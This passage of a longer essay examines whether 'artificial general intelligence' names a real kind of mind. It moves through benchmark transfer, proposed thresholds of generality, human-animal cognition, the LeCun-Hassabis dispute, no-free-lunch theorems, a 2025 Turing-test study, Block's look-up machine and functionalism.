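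A high score on an old test may also fail to carry over to a new one. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI worried that models might have learned about historical vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0 per cent. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, but prior exposure could account for some of the difference. Astra still did far better than Sol, which dropped from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent (a figure that OpenAI later revised to 11.5, according to TNW). Astra's perfect score was a poor predictor of its performance on new cases, but the original test ranked the two models in the same order as the new one.

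We can predict a model's performance on a new task more confidently when the task resembles ones the model has already passed. Astra's results in games let us infer with some confidence that it will do well in other small environments with fixed rules and quick feedback. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would run a warehouse for a year, a job in which the goals change and nobody scores its decisions.

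## Whether there is a threshold beyond which a mind is general

If there were a threshold beyond which a mind can take on any kind of problem, "general" would name the minds beyond it, and a machine could be general even if its scores were still poor. Its success in games would also be much better evidence about whether it could run a warehouse. Researchers have placed such a threshold at universal computation, the ability to explain, language, and whatever separates people from chimpanzees.

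### Universal computers

The sharpest of these thresholds comes from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. He showed that one such machine can simulate any other if its tape contains a description of the other machine. Computers that can do this, given enough time and memory, are universal, like the reference machines in Legg and Hutter's formula. Universality explains why a laptop can run a chess program and then a weather forecast without new hardware.

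A person with a pencil and unlimited paper meets the threshold of computational universality, because they can follow any machine's instructions by hand. A language model with external memory can meet it too. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that such a model could carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine without any change to its parameters.

But many other things are universal too, including a new laptop that has never learned anything and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Strictly speaking, no physical object is universal, since none has unlimited memory. The label also fails the inference test, which counts only properties outside the definition. If we know that something is universal, we know what programs it could run, but not whether it contains a program worth calling a mind.

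### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks a general mind requires more than computation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to create an explanation of anything that can be explained. He compares this to other "jumps to universality", in which a small improvement to a system removes its limits. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols as numbers grow, while ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any number. Deutsch thinks our ancestors' minds made a similar jump.

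Deutsch's threshold would explain the difference between science and an ape's repertoire of behaviors. Archaeologists have found stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees still crack nuts that way. Over the same period people went from bronze tools to nuclear reactors. Deutsch counts every human being as past the threshold, including the many generations whose tools hardly changed, because he blames their stagnation on societies that discouraged criticism. In his view no other animal is past it, and no program was in 2012, when he wrote that research on AGI had made no progress in six decades.

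The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to test whether a mind is general. People have explained a finite number of things so far, and a mind with limits only slightly beyond those things could have explained them all too. Deutsch would answer that he bases his case on the universality of computation, not on our record, and he also infers that no other mind could understand what we in principle can't. But then we need a way to tell explaining from computing, for example to decide whether a language model that produces a new and correct proof has explained something or only calculated it. Deutsch's examples don't provide a criterion, and until somebody supplies one, we can't use his threshold to classify machines.

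### People and chimpanzees

In Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, defines an AGI as a machine with the same "significantly more generally applicable" intelligence that distinguishes humans from chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People can also drive cars and do algebra, although neither existed while their brains were evolving.

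The argument for a real division is that humans are ahead of other animals in so many areas at once. Natural selection never favored proving theorems or landing probes on Mars, yet the only species that does one also does the other. These tasks presumably share some underlying mental work, and something in the human brain must do that work better. Because generality is defined by breadth rather than level of skill, a machine that learned new subjects as broadly as people do but less well in each would still be general. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is not general however well it plays, because it can learn only Go.

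Language models are harder to classify. They can discuss nearly any subject, but their training text covered nearly every subject, so this breadth is weak evidence that they could learn something new. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are more relevant, since Arbital's criterion requires the ability to learn domains that a system "had no inkling of when it was switched on".

Much of what looks like individual brilliance in humans is inherited know-how. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of supplies and died in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers had eaten nardoo, a local fern, without the preparation that makes it safe. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like this to argue that human success depends on know-how that groups accumulate. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old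 children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, and about twice as well on problems that involved learning from others or reading their intentions.

A little arithmetic shows how a small difference in copying could produce an enormous difference in results. If each generation keeps a fraction $r$ of its know-how and adds one unit of its own, the total settles at

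$$K = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

| Fraction kept | Know-how in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 units |
| 0.90 | 10 units |
| 0.99 | 100 units |

Improving copying from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the total by ten, although no individual has become much cleverer. The model also allows for a true threshold if people invent more when they know more. Know-how then grows without limit once each unit leads on average to more than one unit in the next generation. That threshold applies to populations, though, so a single mind could be on either side of it depending on the population it belongs to.

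Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees don't acquire ours. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from infancy, and after years of teaching she could say about four words. So there is some difference between individual human and chimpanzee minds. That difference may be much smaller, and more specifically social, than the two species' achievements suggest.

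### Darwin's claim and its critics

Biologists and psychologists have argued for a century and a half about how human minds differ from those of other animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". He collected evidence of curiosity, memory, imagination and tool use in animals, and inferred that human minds had developed from minds like theirs by small steps.

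In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accept that human brains evolved gradually but deny that human and animal minds form a continuum. They argue that many animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another. Only humans, in their view, can reinterpret these relations in terms of abstract roles, which lets them see that two situations have the same structure even when nothing in them looks alike.

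Edward Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons and baboons to tell displays of sixteen identical pictures from displays of sixteen different ones. The animals learned this and could do it with new pictures, but they did worse when the displays had fewer pictures, and poorly with only two. They seem to have responded to how much variety a display contained rather than grasping "same" and "different", because someone who had grasped those concepts would find two pictures the easiest case.

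Penn and his co-authors found a similar pattern in studies of analogy, of cause and effect, and of what animals know about other minds. This breadth is the best feature of their case. If one missing ability explains failures in areas as different as tool use and understanding other minds, then knowing whether a mind can reason about abstract relations helps us infer what other abilities it has. A list of separate human talents would not support such inferences.

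The journal printed replies alongside the paper. Louis Herman and colleagues pointed to bottlenose dolphins. One of theirs, Akeakamai, had learned a language of gestures in which the order of the signs determined whether she should take the surfboard to the person or the person to the surfboard, and she acted accordingly, which looks like a grasp of roles. José Luis Bermúdez questioned whether the hypothesis explains the differences or merely redescribes them. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie, and separately Gary Lupyan, suggested that words and other symbols produce much of the gap. For example, chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match pairs by whether the items within each pair are the same or different, which chimpanzees without such training usually can't do.

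Later experiments narrowed the gap a little further. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical items, spontaneously matched pairs by the relation between their members. A sceptic can still say that the crows matched the amount of variety in each pair. Sceptics can always find such an explanation for a single task, but some of these explanations would imply that humans lack the ability too. Povinelli had turned over a tube containing a trap, which made the trap harmless, and had taken a chimpanzee's continued avoidance of it as a sign of poor causal understanding. Francisco Silva and colleagues gave similar problems to adult humans, who often avoided the harmless trap as well.

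On balance, the evidence favours a modest difference in kind. No other species combines relations as freely as people do, and this shows across many tasks. But parts of the ability appear separately in dolphins, crows and apes, training in symbols strengthens it, and the species that might have had intermediate abilities, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. Darwin could be right about how the difference arose even if Penn and colleagues are right about what it now amounts to.

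Holyoak later studied the same question in a machine. In 2023, he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of a set of analogy problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried letter puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did well, but the GPT models of the time did much worse than they had with the normal alphabet. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the results suggest that a machine could pass the tests that apes fail and still lack some of the flexibility that made those tests interesting.

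### Language

Several replies to Penn and his co-authors pointed to language, and two computer scientists have made it the threshold for machines. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that existing language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now count as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and awkward.

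Agüera y Arcas told Musser in 2026 that language is an "AGI-complete" task. A chess engine and a language model each train on a single task, but predicting the next word draws on almost everything that people write about. Being able to add helps a model continue a sum correctly, and working out who did it helps it predict the last page of a detective story. Once a model has mastered the task, he says, users can ask it for an open-ended range of things. It can also call on other programs where it is weak. People and all competent language models pass his threshold, while chess engines and chimpanzees do not. The threshold would explain why language models turned out to be broad when the superhuman game-playing programs before them were not.

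The word "complete" overstates what he has shown. Computer scientists call a problem NP-complete if they can prove that every problem in a large class, NP, converts into it efficiently, so that a fast method for solving it would give them a fast method for solving all the others. Nobody has a comparable proof for language. We can state almost any task in words, but it doesn't follow that mastering language is enough to solve it. For example, someone can read a good description of how to ride a bicycle and still be unable to ride one.

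Musser also discusses evidence from brain damage. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words may still be able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence but could still solve sums with brackets. Language and reasoning are therefore at least partly separate in the adult brain.

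Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated. This is a fair defence of his claim about machines, but it weakens the analogy with people that made the threshold attractive. The brain-damage evidence is also limited, because all these patients had learned language before they lost it. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a conventional language. They held jobs and handled money, but had trouble matching the exact number of objects in sets larger than three. Language may help people develop some abilities that they can later use without it.

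There is also no obvious threshold. As models get larger, their text improves and the range of tasks they can do grows. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Neither remark shows that Astra isn't general, since most people also lack the spark he has in mind, but he and Agüera y Arcas plainly mean different things by "general".

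### Whether people are general at all

All these thresholds count humans as general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is a mistake. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that people only seem general to themselves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he describes human intelligence as a set of abilities that evolved because they helped us survive. He argues that a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess if our intelligence were general.

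LeCun developed the argument in 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They argue that people test generality on problems that occur to them, which are mostly problems human minds can handle. People don't notice that the other problems are missing, because they can't think about them. They would drop the term AGI and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, as well as learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, without a fixed checklist of abilities.

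They also expect specialists to outperform general systems. Training a model on several tasks at once sometimes makes it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same parameters. DeepMind's AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by concentrating on that task. A system that has to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry will probably do worse than a specialist at each, they argue, unless it develops specialised parts inside. But that exception covers the human brain and the many language models that send each piece of text to only some of their components. A general system could also build or call a specialist when it needs one, as people did when they built the chess gadget.

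The claim about blind spots seems half right. There may well be problems that no human could formulate, and we can't count them. But we have found many of our weaknesses, including the poor performance at chess that LeCun himself cites. We know we can't see ultraviolet light or picture four dimensions, and we partly compensate with instruments and equations. A creature that can discover its own limits and work around some of them is less narrow than its unaided abilities suggest.

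Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he argues that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and he regards brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also finds it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

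LeCun replied that most of the disagreement was about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper is a universal computer, but that person would be hopelessly inefficient at the great majority of problems, and no actual mind has unlimited time. He and his co-authors add that planning in arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect broad generality to require little computation.

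LeCun and Manyika discuss the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. It was supposed to handle any problem that they could express as a search for an answer, but the searches could be too large. For example, suppose a program has to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are 181,440 different round trips through ten cities and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ through twenty-five. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need roughly ten million years to try all the trips through twenty-five cities, so a universal machine that can solve the problem in principle can still be too slow to be useful.

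This is a good objection to Hassabis's wording, but it doesn't show that useful generality is impossible. By 2006 mathematicians had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points that a laser had to visit in making a computer chip, and had proved that it was the shortest. They did this without trying every route, by exploiting regularities that a blind search doesn't use. Whether a mind can be general with a reasonable amount of computation depends on how much regularity its problems contain.

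LeCun also makes a counting argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If we treat each as on or off, recognising a pattern means computing a function from a million bits to a yes or no, and there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ such functions. A brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ possible wirings, so human vision can compute only a vanishingly small fraction of these functions. The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to every physical object. Writing down one arbitrary function of this sort would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits, a number with 301,030 digits, which is far more than the observable universe could hold. By this standard a person and a thermostat are both extremely specialised, so we would still need another term to describe how they differ.

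### No Free Lunch

LeCun and Manyika record a more famous reason why nothing can be completely general. LeCun cites the "no free lunch" theorems, by which he takes it that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. David Wolpert proved the best-known versions in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. For learning from examples, the theorem concerns a finite set of inputs $X$, each of which has a correct label, 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. Write $f$ for an assignment of labels to all the inputs, and $A(L, f)$ for the share of the unseen inputs that learner $L$ gets right when $f$ is the truth. Then for every learner,

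$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}} \sum_{f} A(L, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Averaged over all possible assignments with equal weight, every learner does exactly as well as a coin toss on what it hasn't seen.

With two inputs, A and B, there are only four ways to assign the labels, so we can check them all. Each learner sees A's label and has to predict B's.

| Label of A | Label of B | "Same as A" | "Opposite of A" | "Always 0" |
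|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Total right** | | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

Whatever label A has, two possibilities remain, and they give B different labels, so any guess about B is right in one and wrong in the other. The same reasoning holds with more inputs, because the labels a learner has seen never rule out any combination of labels for the inputs it hasn't seen.

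The theorem's result depends on giving every row equal weight. If the two rows in which A and B have the same label are weighted at 40 per cent each, and the other two at 10 per cent each, then "same as A" is right 80 per cent of the time, "opposite of A" 20 per cent, and "always 0" still 50 per cent. Some learners are then better than others, which is consistent with the theorem.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that if all assignments were equally likely, the next label would be as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever pattern had come before. Somebody who had seen the sun rise every day of their life would have no reason to expect it tomorrow. Nearly all the assignments are patternless. Fewer than one in 500,000 long strings of labels have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. LeCun makes a similar observation to Manyika, that by any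 measure of complexity almost everything is random. But the problems people try to solve, such as recognising faces or forecasting the weather, come overwhelmingly from the tiny structured remainder.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learners do better than others on average when simple assignments are given more weight. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do. The no-free-lunch theorems, which some researchers cite to show that there can be no general-purpose learning algorithm, weight all assignments equally. A preference for simplicity isn't specific to any subject, so a learner that has it can do well at any structured problem, whether in botany or in grammar. However, the ideal learners in the proof are computable only in the limit, so a program could get closer and closer to their predictions but could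 never determine how close it was. Which assignments count as simple also depends on the choice of reference machine.

Real networks seem to have some of the same preference. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit the structure that real problems share. The theorems therefore don't establish LeCun's conclusion about minds in our world. They compare averages, so they also don't establish how many tasks a system can learn efficiently. They do show that every successful learner must assume something about its problems, which Hassabis had already conceded. The assumption might be as narrow as "this is a game of chess" or as wide as "the future will resemble the past in some way that has a short description", and the wider one is hardly a specialisation in the ordinary sense.

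### What a mind can do, learn, or do without limits

Much of this dispute comes from confusing what a system does well today with what it could learn to do in a realistic time, or with what it could do given unlimited time and memory. A newborn can learn a great deal despite doing almost nothing well, while a calculator does arithmetic very well but can't learn.

| Speaker | Claim | What it is about |
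|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A cheap gadget beats people at chess | Performance today |
| Hassabis, replying to LeCun | Brains and AI models can learn anything computable | Unlimited resources |
| Deutsch | People can explain anything that can be explained | Unlimited resources |
| Agüera y Arcas | Users can ask a language model for an open-ended set of things | Performance today |
| Yudkowsky | People can learn subjects for which evolution never prepared them | Learning |
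| Goldfeder, LeCun and co-authors | The goal should be fast acquisition of useful skills | Learning |

LeCun's chess example and Hassabis's Turing machines don't contradict each other, because a person can be a universal computer and still lose at chess to a gadget. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, a month after his reply to LeCun, Hassabis said that current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Since he also counts large AI models as approximate Turing machines, he can't think that universality is enough for AGI. LeCun rejects the word "general", but he told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day match humans in every domain.

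Hassabis's claim is too strong even for a system with unlimited resources, if "learning" means predicting what comes next. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence of 0s and 1s by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the opposite of its next guess. The predictor gets every term of this sequence wrong, so no computable mind can learn every computable pattern. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, discussed this result in 2006. It may matter little in practice, because natural processes don't depend on our predictions, but an opponent who knew exactly how a system worked might act to make its predictions fail.

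There is a sharp threshold for what a system could do with unlimited resources, but nearly everything crosses it. Performance today varies by degree, and where we draw lines depends on human interests. If any threshold deserves to be called "general", it has to do with learning, and the two camps disagree less about that than they seem to. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence requires a machine that can learn whatever humans can do and more, which is at least as broad as most people's idea of AGI. The definition leaves open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful, so that part of its boundary also depends on human interests.

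Speed of learning varies smoothly, and a machine that learns twice as fast as another has not obviously crossed a threshold. Retention is a more promising candidate. A learner that keeps what it has learned, and can use it to learn the next thing more easily, will get increasingly far ahead of one that starts afresh each time. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, says that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience. A fair test would give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for a year, and compare how quickly each picks up a new task in the first month and in the twelfth.

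## Whether humans and machines that do the same things have the same kind of mind

Suppose the model and the new employee both did well over the year, and by the twelfth month were picking up new tasks about equally fast. Some philosophers would put them in the same class on that evidence alone. Others would first want to know how the model did it, because an imitation of a skill can look like the real skill for a year and then fail.

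### The argument from behaviour

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego, two of them philosophers, argued that the comparison with people has already come out in the machines' favour. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, reason roughly as follows:

1. Humans are the clearest case of general intelligence.
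2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should hold machines to the same standard.
4. Current language models perform comparably to people across many subjects.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

According to Johnson, who described the work for the university, Chen and colleagues sort evidence of general intelligence into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. They think that models have reached every tier but the highest, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

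They offer no cut-off, writing in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy news site, that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think we can recognise clear cases without one, since humans plainly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. That is a reasonable way to treat a kind without a sharp boundary. But a language model resembles a person in some respects and a calculator in others, so the clear cases help only if we know which resemblances matter.

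The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, questions Chen and colleagues' assumption that humans have general intelligence. They think Alan Turing would have shared it, but Easwaran isn't sure. A universal computer usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates. If intelligence includes responding in good time, the imitator could be much less intelligent than the original, so universality in computing doesn't obviously carry over to intelligence.

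This weakens the argument only to a limited extent, because its conclusion can be that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current models. That still puts humans and models in the same class, whatever we call it. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply, objects that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so models have it in one sense and not in another. The weighting argument raised the same problem for any overall comparison.

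### The Turing test of 2025

Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for five minutes, and then said which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

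Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to write like a young, introverted person who used slang and didn't know much. The others received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Each percentage is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine over the real person as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
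|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that spots keywords and returns stock replies, was included to check that interrogators could detect a weak opponent, and they mostly could. But interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, rather than the real person, significantly more than half the time.

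It is less clear what the result shows about intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Verdicts were especially accurate when the interrogator chose a witness as human because the witness didn't know something, so a model had to avoid showing too much knowledge. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people accept that models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, while others deny that they have passed. For Chen and colleagues, the olympiad problems are better evidence than the small talk.

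### A machine that looks everything up

Even a machine that always answers sensibly might not have the same kind of mind as a person. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block described a machine meant to show this. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far.

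The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly in both games, but anyone who learns his method stops admiring his chess.

Nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and about a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives

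$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, against perhaps $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter. If "intelligent" simply *means* "able to give sensible answers", then an unintelligent machine that gives them must be impossible even in imagination, and it isn't.

As an argument about the meaning of the word, this seems right, though *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees and argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner workings. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good *evidence* of intelligence, and for that claim the machine's size matters a great deal. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. It can't contain a table of all conversations, so when it answers a question nobody has asked before,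 it must be doing something other than looking up the answer.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who used Block's machine to argue against Chen and colleagues, says language models now prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Block has a better fallback argument, which is that a machine that only has to do as well as a bored and distracted person could combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. That possibility weakens the evidence from five minutes of small talk much more than the evidence from a new proof.

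Block thinks an intelligent machine could work differently from a person. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds process information quite differently. He says that denying they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out one way of producing sensible answers as intelligent and leaves the others open, and he doubts that all intelligent behaviour comes from a single natural kind of processing.

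### Knowing where the behaviour came from

Maudlin also rejects the claim that people and machines deserve the same standard of evidence. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many skilled people had been making imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. We already know that another person has a brain like ours and went to school, so when they answer well, we have good reason to think they did it roughly as we would. But we know that engineers trained a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it another way to produce similar answers.

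This is sound as a point about evidence, and taking it into account isn't prejudice. It does mean we should look harder at the machine, as a shopper could cut the apple open. Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never persuade him, however good, but that he could in principle accept evidence about how the model produced it.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, describes a different asymmetry. People built language models and know their operating principle, which is the statistical optimisation of token prediction (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain the models' behaviour without appealing to understanding, whereas we have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour. On this view, establishing general intelligence in a model would require behaviour that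 the principle could not fully explain.

That standard is too strict, because a complete account of nerve cells would presumably explain everything people do as well, and people would still be intelligent. "Token prediction" describes what the training rewarded, as "leaving descendants" describes what natural selection rewarded. Neither phrase describes the structures that resulted. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors (not the Bergen of the Turing-test study), says we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

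The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that we already know enough about how computers work to conclude that better training only improves their simulation of intelligence. Computers, he says, respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares this to a stage magician's tricks, which may become more convincing but never become magic, because sleight of hand is not the sort of thing that could.

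But some simulations do what they simulate. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but a program that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Whether reasoning is more like the storm or the addition depends on whether the right internal organisation is enough for meaning, and many philosophers think it is. Feser argues against them elsewhere, but the magician example isn't an argument against their view. His essay does identify a real gap in the case for AGI. Chen and colleagues say that a mind needn't copy human architecture. Feser answers that one could say the same to defend the claim that a stone is intelligent, and asks how much a thing can differ from us before it no longer counts as intelligent.

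### Goals, bodies and learning

Other critics deny that models behave comparably to people. Chen and colleagues grant that today's models don't form independent goals, but reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly and never did anything unprompted would still be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this misses the objection, which is that a *generally* intelligent system has to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. The oracle does neither. He seems to be right that the reply shows at most that the oracle is intelligent. People's work includes deciding what is worth doing, which a system that only answers questions leaves to someone else.

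Chen and colleagues answer the objection that AI models lack bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and to an imaginary alien who communicates by radio. Daniel Story noticed an inconsistency in their use of the human standard. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but call it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve movement. They could keep the human standard and count the model's failures at physical tasks, or drop it and explain what replaces it. Hawking is also a poor example of a mind without a body, since he learned about the world as a healthy child.

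The objection from learning is more serious. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the second-best model in the Turing test, on about 15 trillion tokens. A child of about twelve has heard something like 100 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. The two do play chess equally well, but to predict which would do better at a new game, we would want to know how long each took to learn, and a general mind is supposed to be good at new games. Elisa Freschi thinks the easiest explanation of the disparity is that babies recognise patterns while models rely on sheer quantity of data. The ratio alone can't prove that, because a child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution and takes in a great deal besides words, but it does give us a reason to expect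 children and models to work by different mechanisms.

### Eyes and jade

Chen and colleagues call intelligence a functional property that different materials can realise. Functionalists define mental states by what causes them and what they cause. In Block's account, pain is roughly the state that tissue damage tends to cause and that leads to a desire to be rid of the pain and to action against whatever is doing the damage. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists care about the states between input and output. They can therefore agree that the look-up machine isn't intelligent, because nothing in it plays the role of a belief that changes with new evidence.

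If function is what matters, a mental kind can be *multiply realisable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the standard example, which might be a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer, and a state of green slime in an alien. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on the mushroom bodies, which are quite different structures, in bees.

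Philosophers first used multiple realisability to argue that psychology deals with kinds of its own, which no list of brain states could replace. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes how Jaegwon Kim used the same idea to argue against that conclusion. He argued that if pain in humans and pain in slime have nothing physical in common, then what we learn about one gives us no reason to expect the same of the other, and "pain", like "jade", is one name for two kinds.

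Whether Kim is right about a given case depends on how much the function constrains the mechanism. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner and colleagues reported on ferrets whose optic nerves they had redirected, early in life, to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. The two tissues were less different than they first seemed, because doing the same job had made them more alike. Optics similarly constrains how eyes are built, so "eye" is a better label than "jade".

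Feser's stone shows that functionalists also have to say how finely they describe the function. Consider three systems that add two-digit numbers. The first stores all 10,000 sums in a table. The second works from right to left and carries, as children learn at school. The third estimates the rough size of the total, works out the last digit separately, and combines the two. All three give the same answers, but the school method also works for three-digit numbers, for which the table has no entries. When the third system is slightly wrong, it may well get the last digit right and miss by ten.

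| What has to match | Who would join humans in the class | What we could infer about a new member |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to familiar questions | Block's machine, ELIZA on a good day | More answers of the same sort |
| Competence and learning across new subjects | Block's Martians, perhaps some AI models | Success at unfamiliar tasks |
| The steps by which it stores and combines information | Beings that think in the same stages | Typical mistakes, effects of distraction |
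| The activity of nerve cells | Other humans and, in part, other animals | Effects of drugs and strokes |

"General intelligence" fits best in the second row. A description at that level is detailed enough to exclude stones and the look-up machine, which learns nothing, but it still includes the Martians. However, we can then infer little from the label about how a member of the class thinks or when it will go wrong.

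### Familiar and strange intelligence

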